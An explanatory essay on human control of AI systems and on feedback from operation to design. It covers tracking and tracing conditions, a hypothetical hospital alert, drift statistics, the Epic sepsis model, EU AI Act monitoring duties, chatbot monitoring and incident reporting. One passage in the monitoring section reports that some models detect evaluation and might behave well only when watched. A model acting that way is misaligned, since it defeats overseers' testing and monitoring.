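# Feedback from the operation of AI systems to their design, and its place in human control

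## Human control and the route from use back to design

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act without a person directing each step. A system meets it when its behaviour stays responsive to human reasons and when people can rightly be held responsible for what it does. Much of the debate about the standard concerns who watches the machine during operation and who can stop it. But nurses, drivers, clerks and the people a system affects also learn things from its operation that its designers did not know. This knowledge may or may not reach someone who can change the design. The question is whether human control lapses when it does not.

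### An idea from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons through a dispute over British policy. In 2013 the UK government told parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and potentially a legal one. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the UK campaign group Article 36 compared the two statements and concluded that "human control" needed a definition. Humans set some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon, so requiring "human control" alone rules out very little. The group called for *meaningful* control over each individual attack. This would require that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target and the likely effects, that a human take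 a positive action to start the attack, and that those who made the assessment and carried out the attack be accountable for the outcome. Later that year, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), the group asked diplomats at what point control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful.

Speakers soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that those who did so might mean control over one attack, over a weapon's critical functions, or over the whole weapon system. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace how meaningful human control became central to the UN talks by 2014 and find that it still has no universally accepted definition. In November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026),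 governments gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Red Cross is still asking for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave the phrase "meaningful human control" a structure that engineers could work with. They began from a theory of responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had published twenty years earlier, which holds that a person is responsible for an act when the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A severe phobia defeats the first requirement, because the sufferer sees good reason to step outside but cannot, and brainwashing defeats the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as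 part of the process through which people act, and they derive one condition for meaningful human control from each requirement.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. One example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a "wolf". Its good results therefore did not prove that it met the tracking condition, and only an unfamiliar case would have exposed the fault.

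The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately praise or blame them for it. For example, a drunk driver cannot control the car at the moment of a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink. When a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to a different person, such as a designer or an inspector.

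The tracing condition requires the same person to have both the technical and the moral understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The condition fails in this case even though nobody intends any misuse and all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere.

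Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly picks an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it in this sense, which is why she is culpable. The reasons that a system tracks may also be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's.

### Mending one case and mending all later cases

Scholars in the weapons debate disagreed about how close to the action the controlling human must be. Some insisted on an operator who decides on each attack shortly before it happens, while others thought it enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure it. If they are right, designers should be counted among the people who exercise control.

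Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, develops this point from work on automated driving. A driver is close to the vehicle's operation, while its designers, its regulators and society at large are distant from it. The distant parties exert control through distal updating, in which they deliberately change the system or its users' role. Proximal updating happens close to the vehicle's operation, when the driver or the vehicle itself learns from experience. Calvert finds it striking that the operator is the only human in one well-developed framework for autonomous weapons.

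The distance between use and design matters more as systems do more on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of steps. Their example is an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each item would make the agent pointless, so she sets rules beforehand, inspects the record afterwards and refines the rules. This does more than stop a single email, but it changes only her own agent and leaves the maker's product the same for everyone else. Baum and colleagues treat post-market monitoring, a provider's systematic review of experience after release, as a form of oversight separate from the ongoing control they describe.

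Every morning, software in a hypothetical hospital reads the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results of 100 patients on five wards and flags those likely to become dangerously ill within a day. On an average day, five of the 100 do. The software flags ten patients, including four of those five, and the other six are false alarms. The patient it misses is one of 20 who take a beta blocker, a heart drug that keeps the pulse down. The software relies on a fast pulse as a warning sign and doesn't take medication into account.

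A nurse who finds that fifth patient grey and short of breath will call a doctor whether or not the software has raised an alert. This corrects one case, but the next morning the software scores the next such patient exactly as before. A designer who adds the medication list to the software's inputs changes how all 20 patients on the drug are handled, every day, in this hospital and in any other that has bought the product. Design errors spread just as widely, so a bad update affects all 100 patients, whereas a nurse's misjudgement harms one. Feedback to design concerns changes like the designer's, and the nurse's intervention matters to it only as a source of information.

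### The seven stages of a closed loop

In a closed loop, people who can change the system's design learn what happens when it is used, they act on what they learn, and someone checks the result in use. For the hospital alert, the loop works as follows.

1. Something happens in use. A patient on a beta blocker becomes dangerously ill, and the alert has given no warning.
2. Someone notices. It is not enough to see that the patient is ill; the nurse has to realise that the software should have flagged him. One miss a day over five wards comes to one per ward every five days, and any single nurse will meet one less often than that. She may well put it down to bad luck.
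3. Someone reports it. The nurse fills in a form, and the hospital's safety office passes it to the company that makes the alert. The report can get stuck at either desk.
4. Someone explains it. An analyst lays the missed cases side by side and finds the drug they have in common. The hospital holds the medication records and the company knows which inputs the software uses, so the two usually need each other.
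5. Someone with authority decides. A manager at the company weighs the missed patients against the cost and risk of a new version.
6. Designers change the design. They add the medication list, adjust the scoring, test the new version and release it.
7. Someone checks the change in use. Thirty days bring about 30 patients on beta blockers who fall dangerously ill. The old version would have missed them all. If the new one flags 24, the repair has mostly worked. But if it also flags 25 patients a day where the old one flagged ten, nurses may stop going to look, and the company has swapped one fault for another.

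Real cases are less orderly. A company analyst may spot the pattern in stored data before any nurse complains, so that the same person notices the problem and explains it. A hospital may also act partway through the process by telling nurses to examine everyone on beta blockers by hand. This protects patients in the meantime but doesn't improve the alert.

### Who holds which stage

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definitions used in the EU's AI Act. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Here the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built an alert for its own wards would be both, and its reports would go through fewer steps to reach the designers. Someone who uses a chatbot at home for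 private purposes is not a deployer, so no organisation between that person and the provider collects complaints.

The nurse is a user, working on the deployer's behalf, and the patient is an affected person. *Recital 13*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a system's use may affect people other than the deployer, but the Act's 68 definitions include no term for these people. The regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, is outside both organisations.

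| Party | Within its reach | Usually out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person (the patient) | Living through the event; sometimes noticing and complaining | Knowing that software was involved at all |
| User (the nurse) | Noticing, reporting, putting one case right | The pattern across wards; any change to the software |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Collecting reports, passing them on, suspending use | The inner workings of the alert |
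| Provider (the company) | Explaining, deciding, changing the design | Direct sight of the wards |
| Regulator | Comparing reports from many hospitals; pressing for a decision | Making the change itself |

The legal duties follow much the same line. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it, inform the provider and, where it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend its use. It can notice, report and stop. Redesign stays with the provider. (These duties start to apply only in December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.)

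So the people who see a fault are often not those who can mend it, and up to a point this is sensible. A nurse who could edit the alert might fix it for her ward and break it for the next one, with nobody testing the result. The trouble starts when nothing connects the two groups. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, borrow a rule from research on human-machine systems: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. In symbols,

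responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Ability in their sense includes skill, perception of the state of the system and its surroundings, and the time and tools to act. The nurse perceives the miss but has no authority over the software, so by this rule nobody can fairly hold her responsible for the next miss of the same kind. The company's engineers have the authority and the skill, but they can't perceive the miss until reports arrive. A broken reporting route therefore violates the rule by leaving the provider with more authority than ability.

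Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people to be able to readily trace any consequence of a system's actions to the human decisions that led to it. They concede that this gets difficult when many people and devices contribute to one outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users ought to check whether a system lets them do what they should, and that designers ought to build it so that users can make that check without undue difficulty. For example, a nurse cannot make the check if she has no way to find out whether the alert takes account of medication.

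### Does control lapse when a stage is missing?

Suppose the nurses report the misses, the hospital forwards the reports, and the company files them unread. The alert goes on missing one patient a day. It is not obvious that anyone has lost control, since doctors still examine patients and the hospital can still switch the alert off. The two conditions for human control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state them, concern what a system responds to and who understands it, and neither includes revising the design.

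The opposing case does not depend on later theories that make redesign part of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that if changed facts give people different moral reasons, the system must accommodate the change. The doctors now have a reason to treat patients on beta blockers differently, and the software cannot respond to it. Tracing is weaker too, because the engineers no longer correctly understand what their product does on the wards.

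The effect on human control may depend largely on which stage is missing. If nobody notices the misses, there may be no one who understands what the alert is doing, and both conditions are in doubt. If a manager reads and grasps the reports but decides to do nothing, the alert still misses cases among patients on beta blockers, but the manager understood the fault and can answer for leaving it in place.

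## Monitoring how a system performs after release

A nurse who sees a patient the software missed every few weeks cannot tell whether the cause is a design fault or bad luck, but someone who counts cases on all five wards for several months may be able to. How soon they can detect a fault depends on what the hospital and the company measure and how long it takes to learn whether the software was right.

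### What the hospital and the company can measure

Inputs are the quickest to check because the hospital has them all as soon as the software runs. A series of blank fields may mean that the laboratory has changed its computer system, and a shift in the average age may mean that the wards have admitted a different group of patients. But the inputs alone cannot show whether the alert was correct for any patient.

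Outputs are available just as early. The alert normally flags ten patients a morning, so a morning with 25 flags should be investigated. Either more patients are ill or the software has gone wrong, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. A steady count is also weak evidence that the alert is working, since it could flag the wrong ten patients every morning.

Staff also override the software, for instance when a nurse examines a flagged patient and dismisses the alert. On an average morning six of the ten flags are false alarms, so staff with perfect judgement would override six. If they override nine, the alert may have got worse, or tired staff may have stopped looking. If they override two, the alert may have improved, or staff may be following it without checking. Overrides also leave out the patients the software missed, because there was no alert to dismiss.

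Only outcomes show both a system's misses and its false alarms, but they arrive late, and treatment makes them harder to interpret. If a flagged patient gets antibiotics within the hour and stays well, the flag may have been a false alarm, or it may have prompted the treatment that saved him.

### Drift

Drift is a change after release in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, that makes its earlier test results unreliable. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes a system that meets its standard on one date but later fails it because its environment has changed, without any change to its code, data or model.

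Statisticians distinguish several kinds. Here, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, which is whether the patient falls dangerously ill within a day.

- Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y | X), the risk that goes with any given readings, stays the same. A hospital that admits more elderly patients feeds the alert different readings, but each set of readings means what it meant before.
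- Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, while P(X | Y) stays the same, so that ill patients look the way ill patients always have. In a bad influenza winter, ten patients in 100 might fall dangerously ill instead of five.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. If doctors begin to prescribe a drug that slows the pulse, a pulse of 80 is less reassuring than it used to be.

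The overall error rate combines how common each kind of patient is with how often the software gets that kind wrong:

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(error | x)

The hospital can estimate the first factor from inputs alone, on the same day. To estimate the second it needs outcomes.

Suppose a second hospital buys the same alert. It also has 100 patients on its wards each morning, but 40 take a beta blocker, compared with 20 at the first hospital. As before, five patients fall dangerously ill each day, and the alert misses the ones who take the drug, which is now two per 100 patients. The hospital then moves its heart patients onto these wards, so that 60 patients in 100 take the drug, and the alert misses three per 100.

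The software doesn't read the medication list, so a check on its inputs would show only that pulses have slowed. If the drug lowers a patient's pulse by ten beats a minute, the average over all patients falls by two. With a standard deviation of 15 beats between patients, a routine statistical test would usually detect this fall after about 350 readings, or four mornings. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because many patients stay for days and would be counted more than once. The test would not show why the average fell, and the company might take the change for good news, since a healthier group of patients would also have slower pulses.

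The kind of drift depends on what the software records. If medication were among its inputs, the arrival of the heart patients would be data drift, meaning more patients of a known type. Without that input, their arrival also involves concept drift, because a normal pulse now goes with a higher risk than before.

### How long a rise in errors takes to show

To confirm that misses have risen from 2% to 3%, the second hospital has to compare the alert's output with what happened to the patients. The number of cases it needs is

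n = [(z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The value z₁ = 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. The value z₂ = 0.842 gives the test a power of 80%, meaning that it catches a real rise of this size four times out of five. With the hospital's figures,

n = [(1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,400.

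In 1,400 cases, the hospital would expect 28 misses at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and it would raise an alarm at about 37. In the first 100 cases, it would expect two misses at the old rate and three at the new one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Staff cannot study every chart, so suppose that reviewers read a random one in ten. They wait 30 days before judging each case so that late laboratory results and any return to hospital are on file. This wait is the outcome delay, the time between a system's output and the moment anyone can know whether it was right. At 100 patients a day, the reviewers collect ten outcomes a day, so 1,400 outcomes take 140 days. The slower pulses showed up in four days, but with the outcome delay the hospital waits 170 days for its answer, and the extra misses continue throughout that time.

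Enough reviewers to read all 100 charts a day would need 14 days of patients instead of 140, but the 30-day delay would remain, so the answer would take 44 days. A larger rise would also take far fewer cases to detect, only about 390 for a jump from 2% to 4%.

Pooling customers' data helps the company detect a problem sooner if it affects all of them, but not if it affects only one. Ten hospitals that each review ten charts a day produce 1,400 outcomes in two weeks, which is enough if misses have risen at all ten. If misses have risen at only one, the pooled rate goes from 2% to 2.1%, and detecting that takes about 123,000 outcomes, or more than three years of reviews. The company would have to test each hospital separately, and would again need 140 days of cases to detect the rise at the affected hospital.

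All of this assumes that the hospital knows the old rate and can find out the truth about each case it reviews. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists both among the obstacles that practitioners report. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and one paper in the review describes true outcomes after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

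### Harms that have not happened yet

Some harms are so rare that reviewers find none. Suppose they have read 1,400 charts without finding a patient who died because of a missed alert. The true rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three gives a quick upper limit. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no such death in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

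p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 1,400 cases the 95% upper limit is 0.21%. The hospital runs the alert on 100 patients a day, or 36,500 times a year, so its clean record is compatible with as many as 78 such deaths a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need 30,000 cases without a death, which would take them eight years at ten charts a day.

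The rule applies only if the rate stayed the same throughout and reviewers would have recognised the event. Drift breaks the first assumption, so charts from before the heart patients moved in no longer count towards the 1,400.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals in the United States adopted it.

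Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared the scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They measured the model's performance by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, while it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

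Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version, so at the low end the model did worse than chance. A hospital could not have used another hospital's result to predict how well the model would do on its own wards.

Epic released a redesigned version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons why the first version may have done poorly. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. It had been tested against outcome labels that were not clinical, and it did not carry over well between hospitals. The second version uses a different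 statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients.

The 2026 study covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The new version triggered the alerts that staff saw, while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

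| Health system | AUROC of the new version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A threshold of 37, which suits Emory, would catch far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

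Because the new version was live, its alerts may have influenced the outcomes used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to order both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is some reassurance, but they couldn't run both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

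At Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, the new version did run silently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, collected scores for 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 without showing them to staff, then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. A definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The one used for US hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one used for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A hospital that changed its definition could therefore see measured performance rise or fall even if the software and patients stayed the same.

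Dutta and colleagues also recalculated the results using only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors request when they suspect sepsis. An alert adds little once the doctor has begun to worry. With this restriction, the AUROC under the research definition dropped to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar comparison at their four sites. Dutta and colleagues checked performance week by week and detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

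Hospitals have been slow to switch. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August 2025, the second was in use for live predictions at 95 organisations, which had 731 hospitals between them, but more than 100 still used the first. That was nearly three years after Epic released a replacement and four years after the Michigan study.

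Outside researchers published the evidence, and they did so late. The Michigan results appeared three years after the first version's release, and the first large independent test of the second version at several sites also took more than three years to appear. The hospitals already held the records needed for such a test, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without checking them on their own patients.

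### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, providers of high-risk systems will have a legal duty to carry out post-market monitoring. The AI Act regulates these systems most strictly because they could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission with the 2026 amendments, requires a provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

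The article sets no error rate, sample size or time limit. A provider that checks for a rise in misses every month and one that checks once a year could both argue that their monitoring is proportionate. Much will therefore depend on the monitoring plan, which each provider must write and include in the system's technical documentation. The original text of *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan and a list of its required contents by 2 February 2026. The amended text instead calls for guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. A maker of medical devices or other products that already has a monitoring plan under EU product law may add the missing elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent.

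The duty does not extend to sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities. The exemption exists because a police force may not want a software company to know whom it is investigating. But if a face-matching system identifies the wrong suspect, the police may be able to withhold the details its designers need.

The same exemption applies to the deployer's duty to monitor the system and inform the provider, which includes reporting serious incidents at once. Because the provider's instructions shape what deployers watch for, a company that tells hospitals to record only false alarms will hear little about misses. The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control them. At the second hospital, confirming the rise in misses took 170 days. If the hospital kept logs only for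 the minimum period, it would then have less than two weeks to examine the logs of the earliest cases before deleting them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act, applies the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Providers of systems in the listed areas may therefore have only three months between the Commission's template and the start of their duties.

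Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives an earlier date of 2 August 2026 for the monitoring duty on AI in regulated products. This may be because the amendment postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But the postponed chapter contains the rules on which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet. Until those rules apply, Article 72 covers few systems, if any, so the Commission's dates are probably right.

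The Act covers systems already on the market when its rules start to apply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This has an awkward effect on feedback, because a company that leaves its old alert unchanged may never have to monitor it under the Act, while a competitor that makes a major repair takes on the full set of duties.

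### Chatbots and other general-purpose models

A chatbot is harder to monitor than a sepsis model, which has one task and makes predictions that doctors can eventually check. People use chatbots for recipes, legal questions, computer code and companionship. In most conversations nobody has defined what would count as an error, and the provider seldom learns what the user did with the answer. Employees could not read millions of conversations a day even if users agreed to it.

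Some providers use software to study conversations in bulk instead. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. The tool then groups similar summaries and writes a title and description for each group. It drops groups that are too small, because a description of a handful of people could identify them. Analysts work with the groups and their sizes.

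OpenAI has used automated classification for a similar purpose. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had language models sort users' messages into categories so that no researcher had to read them. Within about a year, messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, which is input drift on a very large scale. If a provider had tested its model mainly on office tasks, those tests would have covered a shrinking share of what people asked.

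The method can also pick up rare problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A hospital that reviews ten cases a day would take 300 days to review 3,000, and would expect to find fewer than three events that rare. In 1.5 million conversations, even a rate of one in 10,000 yields 150 cases. However, the study measured the potential for harm in the text and did not follow users to find out what happened to them.

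Rao and colleagues list several limits that Clio's developers and other researchers acknowledge. Clio cannot establish for certain what a user intended by a request or directly observe the full effects of AI on society, and patterns among one company's users may not hold for another's. Merging more conversations helps protect users' privacy, but it also makes a fault that affects a few dozen users more likely to disappear into a larger group or drop out altogether. Automatic filters for personal data also have gaps. In research on a public collection of chatbot conversations, they mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit storytelling.

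Developers see less of how their models are used when other companies build products on them. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless the company deploying it monitors this and tells the developer, and the developer may have promised business customers not to share their data. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy on their own computers without its conversations passing through the developer's systems.

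### The state of monitoring in practice

The review by Rao and colleagues is one of the broadest recent accounts of how organisations monitor AI after release. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten US federal agencies. It mainly covers generative AI, but Rao and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other systems. They conclude that people across the field agree that monitoring is needed, but that proven methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage.

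The paper divides monitoring into six categories. The hospital's count of misses belongs to the first, whether a system still works as intended. The others cover its infrastructure, its interaction with people, its security, its compliance with rules and its large-scale effects. Interaction with people made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the paper suggests that researchers may have neglected it. Overrides belong to this category. Studying how nurses respond to an alert requires observing them, and one workshop participant complained that even studies exempt from the usual ethics rules can wait months for approval.

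Many of the obstacles are organisational. Participants said that monitoring is expensive, that customers may not want to pay for it, and that companies have little reason to report what goes wrong. Logs are scattered across different systems. Vendors release new versions so often that a deployer may still be collecting outcomes for one when the next arrives. For the second hospital, which needs 170 days to confirm a rise in misses, two updates a year would make most of its results out of date.

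Some advanced models, unlike the sepsis model, can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests and in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues also cite researchers who warn that a model might behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other aims when it does not. Input checks and error counts would be of limited help here, because they rely on the reviewed cases resembling the rest.

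The workshop comments come from notes of what participants said, and the review does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well. It is better evidence of which problems practitioners run into than of how common those problems are. Some comments concern what to do after monitoring finds a problem. One participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear, and another asked where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

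## Reporting incidents and near misses

Reports can help explain the errors that monitoring counts. A hospital that reviews ten charts a day can estimate how often its alert is wrong, but a nurse's account of one patient the alert missed may help the company that developed it work out why. The account can also arrive within days, if the nurse sees that there is something to report, knows whom to tell and doesn't expect to suffer for it.

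An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. If the alert does not go off for a sick patient, but a nurse notices in time that he is ill and he recovers, the hospital has had a near miss.

### A report's path from the ward

Suppose nurses on all five wards fill in a short form whenever a patient becomes dangerously ill without an alert, and the form asks which drugs the patient takes. The software misses one patient a day, so after five days the hospital's safety office has five forms, and every one of them lists a beta blocker. One in five patients on the wards takes such a drug. If the drug had nothing to do with the misses, the chance that all five patients would be taking it is

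0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. Even if an analyst searched for the same pattern among 50 equally common drugs, the chance of finding one by coincidence would be below 2%.

Unlike a chart review, the forms can't show how often the alert fails, because nobody knows how many misses went unreported, but they can show what the missed patients have in common. What nurses report depends heavily on the form's wording. If it mentioned only software malfunctions, most nurses would leave it blank, since the alert ran as designed.

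Then one of the missed patients dies. The event may cross a legal threshold, and the people handling the report have to judge whether the software contributed. The nurse tells the safety office, the safety office tells the company, and the company decides whether to notify an authority. Any of them can stop the report by attributing the death to the illness. Few people go straight to the authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll on faulty consumer products in which 81% of people with a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

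In most of the legal schemes below, the company writes the report, so the information moves away from the designers and towards the regulator. Reporting improves the design only if the duty to file makes the company examine an event it would otherwise have ignored, or if the regulator compares reports from several companies and sends back what it learns.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

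Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems both help an industry learn about its hazards and hold companies to account. The two aims call for opposite designs, because people report more when they don't fear punishment, but a system that never punishes does little for accountability. Industries that pursue both aims usually run separate systems. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and other staff, alongside compulsory accident reports.

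Compulsory reporting suits severe harm, which is rare and hard to hide. It can also change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general, after which consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. But companies exploit gaps in the wording. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts of it even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints related to breaches fell by 13%.

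Near misses far outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety events caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Most industries keep near-miss reporting voluntary, because an authority can hardly enforce a duty to report something that left no trace. Specialists agree that nobody should face punishment for reporting their own near miss.

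Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people don't report, and it persists even where reports are anonymous. Anonymity also prevents follow-up questions, since an investigator can't call an unknown nurse to ask what the patient was taking. A confidential system allows them, because the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it from everyone else. If the recipient is a regulator, it can order changes, but it can also punish, and it may be reluctant to collect evidence that its own oversight failed. A neutral body can win trust more easily but has no power to make anyone act.

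### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

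A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, describes the event on a form and sends it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the form and may telephone the pilot for details. They remove everything that could identify the pilot and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, date-stamped as proof of filing. The anonymous account goes into a public database. If it points to a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

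The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA may not use the report against the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have a clean record for the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days. These terms give a pilot who has just made a mistake a strong reason to report it quickly.

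The system has received more than two million reports by Wei and Heim's count, and it has revealed hazards that no other source did. It has proved difficult to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. Competition makes them reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. AI companies may also worry less about a regulator's penalties than about lawsuits and lost customers, which no regulator can waive. The FAA, by contrast, can offer pilots relief from the penalty they fear most, because the agency itself would impose it.

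### Crash reports for automated vehicles

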